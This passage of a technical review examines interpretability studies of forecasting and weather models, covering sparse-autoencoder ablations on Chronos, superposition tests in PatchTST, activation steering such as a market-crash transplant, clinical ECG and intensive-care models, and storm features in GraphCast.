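The ablations used ETT, a benchmark of load and oil-temperature records from electricity transformers. Mishra set one feature's activation to zero, inserted the SAE's output into the model and measured the change in CRPS (lower is better). The main run covered 64 features in each of three encoder layers.

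| | Encoder layer 5 | Encoder layer 11 | Encoder layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features with a label | 4.9% | 25.8% | 59.8% |
| Features active at all | 4.8% | 23.3% | 54.0% |
| Most common labels | high frequency (97), high volatility (68) | upward level shift (1,024), noise (413) | seasonality (1,439), upward level shift (1,097) |
| Median rise in CRPS from one ablation | 0.95 | 1.26 | 2.98 |
| Largest rise in CRPS from one ablation | 26.32 | 38.61 | 11.65 |
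| CRPS at the start and end of removing 64 features together | 7.05 → 21.54 | 2.61 → 25.32 | 3.62 → 2.73 |

A larger run on encoder layer 23 added 200 ablations, bringing the total to 392, and CRPS rose in every one. Mishra concludes that the model uses every feature tested and relies more on detecting abrupt changes than on periodic patterns.

The labels only weakly support the second conclusion. Layer 11 has many level-shift features and the most damaging ablations, but the results don't show that the damaging features are the level-shift ones. The labels come from artificial series, while the damage was measured on transformer records. The last encoder layer may also seem richer simply because the SAE used more of its dictionary there, since the share of labelled features closely follows the share that are active at all. In the decoder, only 3.1–5.5% of features received a label.

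### The missing baseline

The larger run gives reason to doubt the causal claim. Removing any one of the 200 features raised CRPS by almost the same amount, 2.37 on average with a standard deviation of 0.03, but features that represent different things should not matter equally. Removing all 200 together barely changed CRPS, from 3.59 to 3.58. Redundancy can't explain both results, because removing one redundant feature would do little harm.

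The SAE's reconstruction error could produce exactly this pattern. That is an inference from the published numbers, and Mishra does not draw it. Let $C(h)$ be the CRPS when the rest of the model receives the original hidden state $h$, $\hat h$ the SAE's reconstruction, and $\hat h^{(-j)}$ the reconstruction without feature $j$. If the "original" score in Mishra's formula came from the unmodified model, each measured effect has two parts:

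$$C(\hat h^{(-j)})-C(h)=\underbrace{C(\hat h)-C(h)}_{\text{cost of inserting the SAE}}+\underbrace{C(\hat h^{(-j)})-C(\hat h)}_{\text{effect of feature } j}.$$

Inserting the SAE worsens the forecast by the same amount whichever feature is ablated. If that amount is about 2.37 and the features have almost no effect, then 200 different ablations would all give about 2.37. Ablating the features together would also give about 2.37, because the SAE's error is present before any feature is removed.

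The starting scores in the table are further evidence that the SAE was probably already in place when the joint removals began. They are 7.05, 2.61 and 3.62 for the three layers. An unmodified Chronos would have the same score in all three cases, because the model and the data are the same. If the SAE was already in place, the unmodified model in the larger run would score about 3.59 − 2.37 = 1.22.

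Measuring CRPS with the SAE inserted and no feature removed would settle whether the 200 effects came from the features or from reconstruction error. A score near 3.6 would mean that they were almost entirely reconstruction error, while a score near 1.2 would mean that inserting the SAE does not worsen the forecasts and that the features do matter.

Mishra offers another explanation for the joint removals. Some features in the last encoder layer may serve other kinds of pretraining data, so removing them would adapt the model to ETT. That could explain the improvement from 3.62 to 2.73 in the smaller run, but not 200 nearly identical losses.

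Studies of language models make it plausible that SAE reconstruction errors substantially harm a model's performance. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that a linear map could predict a large part of an SAE's error from the original hidden state, so the error is not just random noise. Shi and colleagues cite work by Marks and colleagues on circuits, which are partial models built from SAE features. Leaving out the reconstruction errors of the main hidden states severely disrupted these circuits. An SAE's error can therefore include information that the model needs.

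A constant increase in error from every ablation can't explain all the Chronos results. In layers 5 and 11 the largest effect is about 30 times the median, and removing 64 features together made the forecasts much worse. But removing one feature from layer 11 raised CRPS by 38.61, whereas removing 64 together raised it by only 22.71. Mishra chose features by the size of their decoder directions in both tests, so the worst feature was probably among the 64. Removing the other 63 would then have undone some of the harm. This could happen if removing the single feature pushed the hidden state far outside its normal range, in which case the damage is weak evidence of what the feature represents. Testing random changes of the same size would help to show whether this happened, but the study did not include them. Mishra describes the smaller run, with 256 stretches of data and four sampled forecasts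 for each, as statistically limited.

### Testing small forecasters for superposition

Yıldırım asked whether a forecaster needs superposition. The models were single-layer versions of PatchTST with hidden states of 16 to 128 numbers, each trained on one of eight standard benchmarks. The layer's feed-forward network, which processes each patch separately, first expands the hidden state to twice its width. The SAEs reconstructed this wider list with dictionaries 0.5, 1 and 4 times its size. For the ETT models, the list had 32 numbers and the dictionaries had 16, 32 or 128 features.

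Forecast error with the smallest and largest dictionaries differed by only 0.214% on average, even though the larger dictionary reconstructed the hidden states more accurately. If those 32 numbers held, say, 100 features in overlapping directions, a dictionary of 16 features could not separate them, but one of 128 might. Forecasts that use the larger dictionary's reconstructions should then have been clearly better.

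The strength of this evidence depends on the benchmark. Yıldırım also set the whole feed-forward network's activations to zero. On the ETTm2 dataset, this raised the error of 720-step forecasts by only 0.2%, so no dictionary could have made much difference. For 96-step forecasts of electricity use, it raised the error by 131.4%, whereas the smallest dictionary raised it by 3.28% and the largest by 2.89%, with about three features active per patch. A few directions therefore preserved nearly everything the network contributed to the electricity forecast, which is the study's best evidence that these models don't need superposition.

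The test of individual features is less convincing. Yıldırım multiplied the activations of the ten most active features by five, which moved forecasts by an average of 0.031 standard deviations of the data. Yıldırım calls this minimal, but 336-step electricity forecasts moved by 0.061, almost a quarter of the model's average error of 0.262. It is hard to say whether that is small without a random change of the same size for comparison.

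An SAE trained under a strong sparsity penalty might also miss features. Yıldırım repeated the training with weaker penalties, and more features became active, up to 176 of 1,024 on the electricity data. The published results for these runs include the number of active features but not the forecast errors, so a large dictionary with a weaker penalty might still have improved the forecasts. The abstract describes large dictionaries as "largely inactive", but this fits only the Traffic benchmark, where more than half the features were unused at three of the four forecast lengths. At most 7% of features were unused on the other benchmarks.

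### Why linear forecasters keep up

The result bears on an older dispute over whether transformers forecast better than simple linear models. In 2023 Zeng and colleagues introduced DLinear, which splits a series into a smooth trend and a remainder and predicts each future value as a weighted sum of past ones. It matched or beat the transformers of the time on standard benchmarks. PatchTST then put transformers ahead again, but FITS, a 2024 linear model that works on a series' frequencies, matches PatchTST with only 10,000 to 50,000 parameters.

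Yıldırım suggests that the benchmarks contain too few distinct patterns for a larger transformer to do much better than a single layer with hidden states of 16 numbers. However, the single-layer models did worse than the published three-layer PatchTST on some benchmarks. Their squared error was 5–8% higher on Traffic and 16% higher for 336-step forecasts on ETTh2. Yıldırım attributes the larger gaps to a lack of tuning for each dataset and considers superposition an unlikely explanation.

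Kim and Kim (2026) point out in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* that a forecaster without superposition may still compute things that a linear model cannot. Volatility is an example. The patches (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are equally volatile, and the patch halfway between them, (0, 0), is not volatile at all. A linear model, which computes a weighted sum plus a constant, always gives the halfway patch the average of its readings for the other two, so it can't give both volatile patches a high reading and the flat one zero.

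Kim and Kim trained linear probes at successive points inside PatchTST to sort patches into four equal groups by volatility, roughness and how evenly their power is spread over frequencies. At the input to the first layer, probes reached 28–55% accuracy, depending on the property and dataset, compared with 25% by chance. The first layer raised accuracy by an average of 26.7 percentage points, of which 20.4 came from the feed-forward network. A PatchTST trained without attention showed a similar gain of 28.8 points, and its average forecast error was only 2.0% higher.

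The findings are compatible, because a model can compute volatility and also have enough dimensions to store it separately. It is less clear whether the forecasts depend on volatility. Kim and Kim found that disabling the feed-forward network throughout PatchTST raised forecast error by 35.1%. This shows that the network matters but doesn't identify which of its features do. Kim and Kim also tried to erase single properties from the hidden states, but the procedure removed 33% to 94% of the 128 dimensions, and a control with random labels left the result inconclusive.

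Volatility may be of limited use for these benchmarks. It describes how widely future values will scatter, and a model trained on squared error has to predict only their average. A linear forecaster could then ignore volatility with little loss of accuracy.

How a model divides its input also affects how much its feed-forward network contributes. When Kim and Kim gave PatchTST one value per position instead of 16, that contribution fell from 20.4 points to 2.3. A single value has no volatility, so the network has nothing to compute until attention brings in other values. They suggest this may help explain why early transformers, which processed one time step per position, performed worse than DLinear while PatchTST performed better. They call this explanation qualitative because the early models also mixed several variables in each position.

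### What this leaves open for large pretrained models

Results from small models trained on one dataset each don't establish whether Chronos uses superposition. A foundation model for forecasting learns from many domains, so its hidden states have to represent more patterns, although they are also much wider. Yıldırım claims only that a model can do well on the standard benchmarks without superposition.

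Researchers have also used SAEs to find readable features in other pretrained forecasters. Divo, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Zeitgeist in Time Series Foundation Models*, applied them to Chronos-2, a later model in the Chronos family. They report sparse features that match coherent patterns over time and describe the work as an initial step. *TimeSAE* reports similar success on MOMENT-1-large, with an SAE that explained 79% of the variance in the model's hidden states. With 21% unexplained, the same question about baselines arises as for Chronos.

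However, readable features are not evidence of superposition, because an SAE can also find them in a network that gives every feature its own dimension. Heap and colleagues even found them in a network with random weights. Yıldırım's test, which varies dictionary size, addresses superposition more directly, but Mishra used only one size for Chronos.

The number of features an SAE uses depends on the SAE's training as well as on the model, so a higher count in a deeper layer doesn't establish that superposition develops with depth. In encoder layer 5 of Chronos, Mishra's SAE used 4.8% of its dictionary, about 390 features for a hidden state of 1,024 numbers. In layer 23 it used about 4,400, more than four times the number of dimensions. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues with artificial data from two clusters in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary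 of 1,000 features scored better on the SAE's training objective than the best dictionary of two, so an SAE may divide a few real features into thousands.

Large forecasters also seem to have spare capacity. *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models* (Bao, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2026) found redundant components in the middle layers of several leading models. *The Few Govern the Many* (2025) examined eight time-series models and found that only a few layers changed the hidden states much. Many layers were redundant even in larger models with more varied training data. Spare capacity would reduce the need for superposition. It also makes ablations harder to interpret, because when a component that contributes to the forecast is removed, another can take over its role.

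The choice of test data also matters. *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* argues that a pretrained forecaster's performance on new data depends strongly on the domains it was trained on. Mishra's ablations used only records from electrical transformers. A better test for Chronos would vary the dictionary size on data from several domains and compare every ablation with the intact SAE.

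### Fidelity and meaning

Liu and Xie already use the intact SAE as their baseline. Their TSAE is a sparse autoencoder designed for forecasters that handle several variables, such as a transformer's load and its oil temperature. It reconstructs the hidden state for variable $c$ as

$$\hat h = D^{\mathrm{sh}}z^{\mathrm{sh}} + D^{\mathrm{priv}}_c z^{\mathrm{priv}} + b,$$

where $D^{\mathrm{sh}}$ is a dictionary shared by all variables, $D^{\mathrm{priv}}_c$ is a smaller private one for variable $c$, the two $z$ terms are the feature activations and $b$ is a constant. A daily cycle that appears in every variable can use one shared feature, while a pattern peculiar to oil temperature can use a private one. Training encourages this division but does not guarantee it.

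TSAE also decides separately whether a feature is present and how strong it is. The sparsity penalty applies only to the first decision, so it does not directly shrink the strengths. A further penalty discourages features from switching on and off while the signal stays much the same:

$$L_{\mathrm{temp}}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[w_p\,\lVert z_{p+1}-z_p\rVert_1\bigr],\qquad w_p=\exp\!\left(-\frac{d_p^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

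Here $z_p$ contains all feature activations at patch $p$, and $d_p$ is the distance between the raw signals in patches $p$ and $p+1$. With $\sigma = 1$, as in the main experiments, the weight $w_p$ is 1 for identical patches, 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. Features can therefore change freely when the signal jumps. In a final stage of training, Liu and Xie adjust TSAE to keep forecasts from its reconstructions close to the original forecasts.

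They evaluate the features with a protocol called TSEVAL, which has six parts:

1. Fidelity: how closely the reconstruction matches the hidden state.
2. Coherence: whether a feature is active in a consistent set of variables and situations.
3. Calibration: whether its activation follows a measurable pattern in the raw signal, such as slope.
4. Forecast sensitivity: how much the forecast error changes when the feature is missing from the reconstruction.
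5. Hidden-state control: whether subtracting the feature's direction from the original hidden state has a similar effect.
6. Input baselines: whether the feature adds anything to methods that only rank which parts of the input matter.

Liu and Xie compared TSAE with four other types of SAE on PatchTST, at similar levels of activity. TSAE had the lowest reconstruction error on all four datasets. Its reconstructions also changed the forecasts least, with a discrepancy 4.3% below the next-best SAE's on ETTh1, 9.1% on ETTm1, 11.3% on Weather and 26.4% on ETTh2. Its features switched least between neighbouring patches.

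Part of this advantage comes from how TSAE was designed, since it was the only type trained to preserve forecasts and avoid switching, and its private dictionaries can give it more parameters. When Liu and Xie applied the SAEs to DLinear's hidden states instead, two of the other types preserved the forecasts better than TSAE did.

Good reconstruction did not guarantee meaningful features. On ETTh2, an SAE type called JumpReLU distorted the forecasts most, but its features correlated most strongly with patterns in the raw signal (0.75, compared with 0.57 for TSAE). A developer choosing by fidelity alone would have rejected JumpReLU. TSAE also used many features to describe each patch, with about 200 to 250 active, whereas Yıldırım's SAEs, applied to a different part of smaller models, used about ten at most.

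Liu and Xie also removed selected features that followed slope, volatility or similar patterns. They compared the effect of each removal with that of removing a feature that was active about as often but followed the pattern less closely. Removing the selected shared features changed the forecasts 2.0 to 2.4 times as much as removing the comparison features. For private features, the ratio was 2.97 on ETTh1 but only 1.30 on ETTm1 and 1.06 on ETTh2. The test covered a few hand-picked features with 12 examples each, so it can't give a success rate for the whole dictionary. On ETTh2, at least, a private feature's match with a pattern in the signal barely predicted how much the forecast depended on it.

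## Changing hidden states in forecasts of markets and medical signals

A sparse autoencoder gives researchers a list of candidate features to explain, whereas steering can start with a pattern they already know. They measure how the model's hidden states differ between series with and without the pattern, then add that difference to the hidden states while the model processes another series. Researchers have used this method to add waves to flat forecasts and a downturn to the forecast for a calm stock market. The forecasts clearly change, but it is much less clear that the models represent anything as specific as a crash.

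### Adding a trend or a cycle

In *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2025) derived steering directions from artificial series and used them to steer Chronos and MOMENT. MOMENT is pretrained to fill in missing stretches of a series. The work was first released in 2024 and is one of the earliest studies of its kind.

To get a direction for periodicity, they ran constant series and sine waves through the model. At each layer $i$ they took the median hidden states of both groups, $M_i^{\text{sine}}$ and $M_i^{\text{const}}$, and added the difference to the hidden states $h_i$ of a new series:

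$$S_i = M_i^{\text{sine}} - M_i^{\text{const}},\qquad h_i \leftarrow h_i + \lambda S_i.$$

Given a constant series, both models normally return a flat line, but with the direction added they returned a wave. A direction from rising series produced a slope, and a mixture of the two directions produced a rising wave. A strength $\lambda$ of 1 worked for MOMENT and about 0.1 worked for Chronos, while values above 2 could make the output meaningless.

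The steering worked only when the researchers changed every position, possibly because of the data they used. All the sine waves had the same height, period (128 steps) and starting point. $S_i$ has a separate entry for every position, so it may contain that particular wave point by point. Testing for a general "periodicity" direction would require waves with different periods and starting points.

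Wiliński and colleagues also measured where in MOMENT two kinds of series become separable, using the ratio

$$\mathrm{LDR}=\frac{(\mu_s-\mu_c)^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_c^2},$$

where $\mu_s$ and $\mu_c$ are the group averages and $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_c^2$ the variances within each group. Separation appeared only at certain layers and patches. The first and last patches were enough to tell rising series from falling ones, but telling waves from constants took the whole series. The researchers found no particular place where the model separates large waves from small ones. They suggest that this is because MOMENT rescales every input first, which removes most of the difference.

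They then tried steering on ECG5000, a set of heartbeat recordings labelled normal or abnormal. Here the output was a class, which a standard classifier assigned using MOMENT. After steering, all 30 normal heartbeats tested switched to abnormal. The switch is almost guaranteed if the classifier takes MOMENT's hidden states as input, as is usual, because the researchers shifted the hidden states of the normal heartbeats by the typical difference between the two groups. The test doesn't show that a cardiologist would recognise the result as an abnormal heartbeat.

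When a flat series is steered into a wave, there is no true outcome to compare the forecast with. *EIDOS* (2026) applies similar trend and periodicity directions to recorded weather and solar data. *SteerCast* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and checks steered forecasts against what happened next. For each training example, the method records the difference between the hidden states when the history is followed by the true continuation and when it is followed by the model's own forecast. For a new series, it finds similar histories, averages their stored differences and adds the average to the hidden states at every forecasting step.

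Changing the hidden states lowered the squared error in 26 of 30 combinations of model and dataset in one of the two main comparisons, and raised it in three. The largest reductions, 16–25%, were on a time series of births in the United States. The hidden states therefore contain directions that correct real errors, although the method does not identify what pattern each direction represents.

### Transplanting a market crash

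*time2time* (Sanyal, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) examined whether forecasting models have learned a concept of a market crash. The study used daily closing values of the NASDAQ-100, an index of large companies listed on the NASDAQ exchange. It covered four sizes of Chronos and Toto, a 103-million-parameter forecasting model designed for monitoring computer systems.

Each input covered 128 days, with weekends and holidays filled in from the day before. The main calm period ran from January to May 2017 and the 2008 crash period from late July to the end of November. The transplant works as follows:

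1. Run the model on the 2008 data. After a chosen layer, layer 8 in the main experiments, compute the mean $\mu_{\text{crash}}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{crash}}$ of each hidden-state entry over all positions.
2. Run the model on the 2017 data and compute $\mu_{\text{calm}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{calm}}$ at the same layer.
3. Replace each entry $h$ of the 2017 hidden states with
$$\tilde h = \frac{h-\mu_{\text{calm}}}{\sigma_{\text{calm}}}\,\sigma_{\text{crash}}+\mu_{\text{crash}}.$$
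4. Let the remaining layers produce a forecast.

After the 2008 transplant, the forecast for 2017 turned sharply down. The reverse transplant, from a calm period into a crash, removed the predicted downturn. Sanyal and colleagues describe the shifts in Toto and Chronos as comparable in size. The 2008 transplant had a consistent effect in Chronos models from 8 million to 710 million parameters. But they show the shifts only in plots, without numbers for their size, so readers can't compare them with the models' ordinary forecast error.

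The researchers also transplanted statistics from one crash into another. Statistics from the 2000 crash produced steeper declines than those from 2008, and statistics from 2020 produced milder ones. They conclude that the models represent crashes on a continuous scale of severity.

As further evidence, they compared Toto's hidden states between periods. The cosine similarity between the 2000 and 2008 crashes rose from 0.19 in the first layer to 0.97 in layer 11. But the similarity between the 2008 crash and calm 2017 also rose, from −0.31 to 0.74, so part of the convergence is not specific to crashes.

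### A crash or only a fall

The arithmetic of the transplant offers a simpler explanation for the Toto result. Toto combines 64 days into one patch, so 128 days give only two positions. Subtracting the mean of two different numbers and dividing by their standard deviation always gives −1 and +1. Suppose one entry is 2 then 4 in 2017, and 10 then 6 in 2008. The 2017 values become −1 and +1. Multiplying by the 2008 standard deviation of 2 and adding the 2008 mean of 8 gives 6 and 10.

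These are the two crash values in the opposite order. The later layers receive only numbers from 2008, and the 2017 data determine only the order within each pair. Toto's downturn may be little more than its forecast for 2008 at the price level of 2017. Sanyal and colleagues do not discuss this consequence of using two patches.

Chronos has a position for every day, so it preserves more of the 2017 pattern. The transplant could still transfer a steep downward slope and large daily movements without any concept of a crash. Wiliński and colleagues had already shown that a general trend direction is enough to tilt a flat forecast.

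The choice of periods makes this explanation more plausible. The 2020 "crash" input ends on 6 June, after the index had regained its losses. If the model simply responded to the overall direction of the series, the input's statistics would produce a milder decline.

Sanyal and colleagues also generated artificial crashes with an adjustable severity $s$, and higher values produced steeper forecast declines. But $s$ controls the downward drift, the volatility, and the frequency and size of sudden drops together. With their settings, the price typically falls by about 5% over the 256 input steps at $s=0.2$, 37% at $s=1$ and 77% at $s=2$. A model that only extends the slope of its input would therefore also forecast steeper declines at higher $s$. At $s=0.2$, the artificial crash is less volatile than their artificial calm market, yet the forecast still turned down slightly.

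Shuffling the daily percentage changes of the 2008 crash would help separate the explanations. Changes of −2%, −6%, +1% and −3% produce a total fall of about 10% in any order, with the same volatility. If the shuffled series had the same effect as the real one, the effect would not depend on the order of the changes. Reversing the sign of every change would turn the fall into a rise with the same volatility, which would test whether volatility alone lowers the forecast. An equally steep and volatile fall in a river's water level would test whether the effect is specific to markets.

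The experiment also needs a comparison with arbitrary changes. For language models, *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares a steering direction with random directions and directions from other tasks, all scaled to the same length. The equivalent controls here would be statistics from a second calm period and random changes of the same size. Sanyal and colleagues report none of these controls.

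### Single patterns and combinations

A crash combines several simpler patterns, including a falling trend, a sudden drop and a rise in volatility. Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025), in *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, tested how well linear probes can read such patterns from Chronos and MOMENT. They generated seven kinds of series:

- series in which each value partly repeats the one before
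- sudden shifts in level
- random walks
- sums of sine waves
- sine waves with a stretched and squeezed time axis
- steady trends
- sudden changes in variance

At each layer, a probe predicted the number that defined the pattern, such as the slope of a trend or the moment of a shift. Probes could read most patterns by the second layer and improved little after that, though changes in variance became easier to read in deeper layers. The sums of sine waves and the distorted waves were the hardest to read at every layer. Probes did better on Chronos than on MOMENT for every pattern. The study did not intervene on the hidden states, so it does not show which of these quantities the forecasts depend on.

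Pandey and colleagues then combined pairs of patterns by adding two series or inserting a stretch of one into the other. Probes trained on single patterns did worse on the combinations, which the researchers attribute to interference. But in most layers, the hidden state for a combination pointed in almost the same direction as the sum of the hidden states for its parts (cosine similarity close to 1). The clearest exception was a sum of sine waves combined with a level shift.

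These two results are compatible because cosine similarity can stay high even when information is lost. Suppose two patterns have the hidden states (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), with the quantities of interest in the last two entries. Their sum is (20, 1, 1). If the combined series had the hidden state (10, 0, 0), both quantities would be lost, but its cosine similarity to the sum would still be 0.998. Pandey and colleagues also measured relative distance, which would reveal this loss. It was much larger for the sine waves with a level shift than for other pairs.

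The probes may also have failed because of rescaling. Adding two unrelated series that each have a standard deviation of 1 gives a series with a standard deviation of 1.41. If a model rescales its inputs to a standard deviation of 1, a slope of 1 becomes a slope of 0.71. The probe then outputs the smaller number even if the patterns do not interfere.

### Features in heart recordings

Medical studies have recently started using SAEs, though few of the models they examine forecast a continuous quantity. *CADENCE* (Duan, Naik and colleagues, 2026) studied CSFM, a model pretrained on electrocardiograms (ECGs). CSFM turns a recording into hidden states, and separate linear predictors turn those into scores for a diagnosis or a risk. The researchers used about 150,000 ECGs to train SAEs with 8,192 features on CSFM's six layers.

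For each of four targets, the researchers removed the feature that contributed most to the predictor's score. On 80 recordings with high scores, this lowered the score by 0.62 for left bundle branch block (a fault in the heart's electrical conduction), 0.40 for an abnormally wide heartbeat signal, 0.36 for the patient's age, and 0.27 for death within one year. All four changes are in log-odds, so the figure for age is not in years. Removing a random feature with similar activity, or a feature for a different heart condition, left the scores unchanged.

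Those are the right controls, but the test was easy because the features came from CSFM's last layer, and the predictor is a weighted sum of that layer's hidden states. Removing a feature with activation $z$ and direction $d$ therefore changes the score by exactly $-z\,(w\cdot d)$, where $w$ contains the predictor's weights. The researchers chose the feature with the largest contribution, so the score was certain to fall. The experiment shows that the contribution is concentrated in one feature, but not how CSFM computes that feature.

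In *ECG-InterpBench*, Duan and Qiu (2026) trained 450 SAEs on six ECG models and looked for the single feature that best followed each of 49 continuous measurements, such as heart rate. Averaged over layers and dictionary sizes, the correlations on new patients were 0.27–0.35, depending on the model. At one dictionary size, they also tested dictionaries of random directions, and the trained features' correlations were only 0.034–0.088 higher. They state that the benchmark does not establish clinical usefulness.

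### Features in intensive-care models

*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used records from 28,626 intensive-care stays in the MIMIC-III database and 46,140 in MIMIC-IV. Five types of model received the first 48 hours of data on up to 135 variables, including blood pressure, laboratory results and drugs. Each model output the probability that the patient would die in hospital, be readmitted within 30 days or stay longer than a week.

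An ordinary SAE feature describes one position, whereas a medical episode lasts for hours and involves several variables. Yeo and colleagues built this into their SAE. Each of its 1,280 features reads at most five variables and has up to four time windows, or "islands", of the form

$$g(t)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(t-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the centre of the window and $\sigma$ its width. With $\mu = 20$ and $\sigma = 4$, a feature counts fully at hour 20, at 61% by hour 24 and at 1% by hour 32. A separate network then selects the 64 windows that best account for the prediction for each patient.

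One feature combines high lactate, poor circulation and a drug that raises blood pressure. Patients in whom it was active had 6.6 times the odds of dying. Another combines severe acidosis with a type of insulin, perhaps only because the two often occur together in diabetic patients.

To test whether the selected features matter, the researchers replaced the measurements that the features marked as important with the patient's nearest other reading of the same variable. In four of the five types of model, this changed the predictions more than replacing the measurements chosen by existing explanation methods. In one of those four, the average change was 0.097, compared with 0.062 for the best existing method. In the fifth type, it was 0.016, compared with 0.071. The advantage depended on how the measurements were changed. The researchers' method led in only one type of model when they used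 the variable's typical value instead, and in two when they deleted the measurements.

They also removed features directly, and removing the 26 highest-ranked ones changed the predicted probability of death by 0.170, compared with 0.099 for 26 features in random order. Both figures include the SAE's reconstruction error, so that error can't explain the difference between them, though it might in Mishra's ablations of Chronos.

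When the whole method was retrained from a new random seed, 77% of matched features shared at least two of their three main variables. Their activity across patients was less consistent, with a correlation of 0.41. A hospital that retrained the method could therefore find much the same combinations of variables, but the features would not always flag the same patients.

Four experienced clinicians rated 30 feature descriptions written by a language model, giving average scores of 4.07 to 4.40 out of 5. Their agreement on individual descriptions was only fair. They objected to some descriptions that named a specific cause, such as cardiogenic shock, when the variables could not distinguish it from other kinds of shock.

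In a separate comparison of written explanations for 50 patients, a majority of the clinicians preferred the explanations based on the features for their use of medical concepts and practical value. When Yeo and colleagues removed the descriptions in a follow-up test, the features no longer had a clear advantage over a list of important measurements. The study did not test whether the explanations help doctors make better decisions. The features also worked on later patients without retraining, but those patients came from the same hospital.

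## Storm features in the weather model GraphCast

Meteorologists record the position, wind speed and central pressure of every tropical cyclone several times a day, so researchers can check a suspected cyclone feature against these records. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) did this for GraphCast. It found a feature that follows cyclones around the globe. Scaling the feature made a predicted hurricane stronger or weaker while the hurricane's winds and pressures stayed consistent with each other. Later studies support the general result, but a newly trained sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a different list of features, and it is unclear how much of the physical consistency comes from the feature itself.

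### From two weather maps to the next

Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, describe a model that covers the globe with a grid of 1,038,240 points, about 28 km apart at the equator. Each point has 227 quantities. Five belong to the surface, such as temperature and sea-level pressure, and six others, such as humidity and wind, repeat at 37 levels of the atmosphere. GraphCast receives the current state $X_t$ and the state six hours earlier, and computes the change over the next six hours:

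$$\hat X_{t+1} = X_t + G(X_t, X_{t-1}).$$

A ten-day forecast is a rollout of 40 such steps. Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They trained it to minimise squared error, at first over one step and eventually over 12.

An encoder transfers the data from the grid to a coarser mesh of 40,962 nodes, each with a hidden state of 512 numbers. Sixteen layers of message passing then update these hidden states, and a decoder turns the result back into values on the grid. In each layer, a small network computes a message for every link in the mesh. Each node adds up the messages it receives, and a second small network, $N$, uses the sum to update the node's hidden state:

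$$v_i^{\,l+1} = v_i^{\,l} + N^{\,l+1}\Bigl(v_i^{\,l},\ \sum_{j} m_{j\to i}^{\,l+1}\Bigr).$$

Here $v_i^{\,l}$ is the hidden state of node $i$ after layer $l$, and $m_{j\to i}$ is the message from node $j$.

The mesh starts as an icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces. Six rounds of splitting every triangle into four give $10\cdot 4^6+2 = 40{,}962$ nodes. GraphCast keeps the links from every stage, so the 12 original nodes have links about 7,000 km long as well as short ones of about 110 km. The 30,720 nodes from the last split have only short links. Long links let information cross an ocean in one layer, but they also create differences between nodes that are unrelated to the weather.

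### Seasons, sea ice and the mesh

MacMillan and Ouellette ran GraphCast for one step from every six-hourly ERA5 state between 1979 and 2019, which produced 2.39 billion hidden states per layer. They trained TopK SAEs (described in the opening section) on hidden states from layer 8, halfway through the network. Their main SAE has 4,096 features and keeps 32 of them active at each node.

Many features rise and fall with the day or the year. One follows the seasonal heating of deserts, another is active over rainforests, and a third follows the belt of heavy rain near the equator. As a control, MacMillan and Ouellette also trained an SAE on a copy of GraphCast with random weights. Its features had daily and seasonal cycles too, because the input data already contain them, so a cycle is not evidence that the model learned anything. The researchers then compared the 20 most active features from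 each model by eye. Those from the trained model looked more like weather patterns, while those from the random copy mostly marked fixed regions of the globe.

Two features in the trained model follow the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice over the year. GraphCast receives no data on ice, so MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that it infers the ice from the atmosphere, though they add that they have shown only a correlation. A simpler explanation is that the features track the time of year, which is among GraphCast's inputs, along with the sunlight at the top of the atmosphere. Sea ice grows and shrinks on a similar schedule every year.

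GraphCast seems to have learned the normal seasonal cycle of sea surface temperature, which, like sea ice, is not one of its inputs. *Role of the ocean for fast atmospheric evolution revealed by machine learning* (Antonio, Strommen and Christensen, 2026) compared the model's errors in air temperature with sea surface temperature. Over large areas, the errors correlated with the actual sea temperature, but much less with the normal temperature for the time of year. This would be expected if the model had learned the seasonal cycle but couldn't detect departures from it. The sea-ice features may likewise follow the normal seasonal cycle rather than the actual ice. This could be tested by checking whether the Arctic feature was unusually weak in September 2012, when the ice shrank to a record low.

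Other features, which MacMillan and Ouellette call grid-locked, follow the mesh instead of the weather. They consider these features undesirable for interpretation and leave open whether the features also harm the forecasts. Gu and Last (2026) investigated this with the same SAE in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*. They rotated the whole atmosphere around the Earth's axis by five angles and counted a feature as grid-locked if its activity stayed at the same nodes each time. Six features met this criterion.

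Removing one of the six features raised the 48-hour forecast error by 1.50 metres, or 19%. This is the error in the predicted height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, a standard measure of forecast quality. Removing a feature with similar coverage and a fixed pattern over land had almost no effect. Many of the grid-locked features had smaller effects, but at least one feature without a meteorological meaning clearly matters to the forecast.

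The feature's contribution is less clear. It is active at the same nodes whatever the weather, so later layers may depend on it much as they would on a constant. Gu and Last set the feature to zero, but setting it to its average value at each node would show whether its variation carries any information.

### Finding cyclones node by node

MacMillan and Ouellette looked for features that represent extreme weather. They used maps from 2019 to 2021 on which volunteers had outlined three kinds of event. For each feature, they fitted a separate probe to estimate the probability that a node lay inside a cyclone from the feature's activation at that node. They did the same for each neuron (a single entry of the hidden state).

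Only about one node in 10,000 lies inside a cyclone, so a detector that never reports one is right 99.99% of the time. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which ignores correct reports of "no cyclone". It combines precision, the share of reported nodes that really are in a cyclone, with recall, the share of cyclone nodes that the detector reports:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

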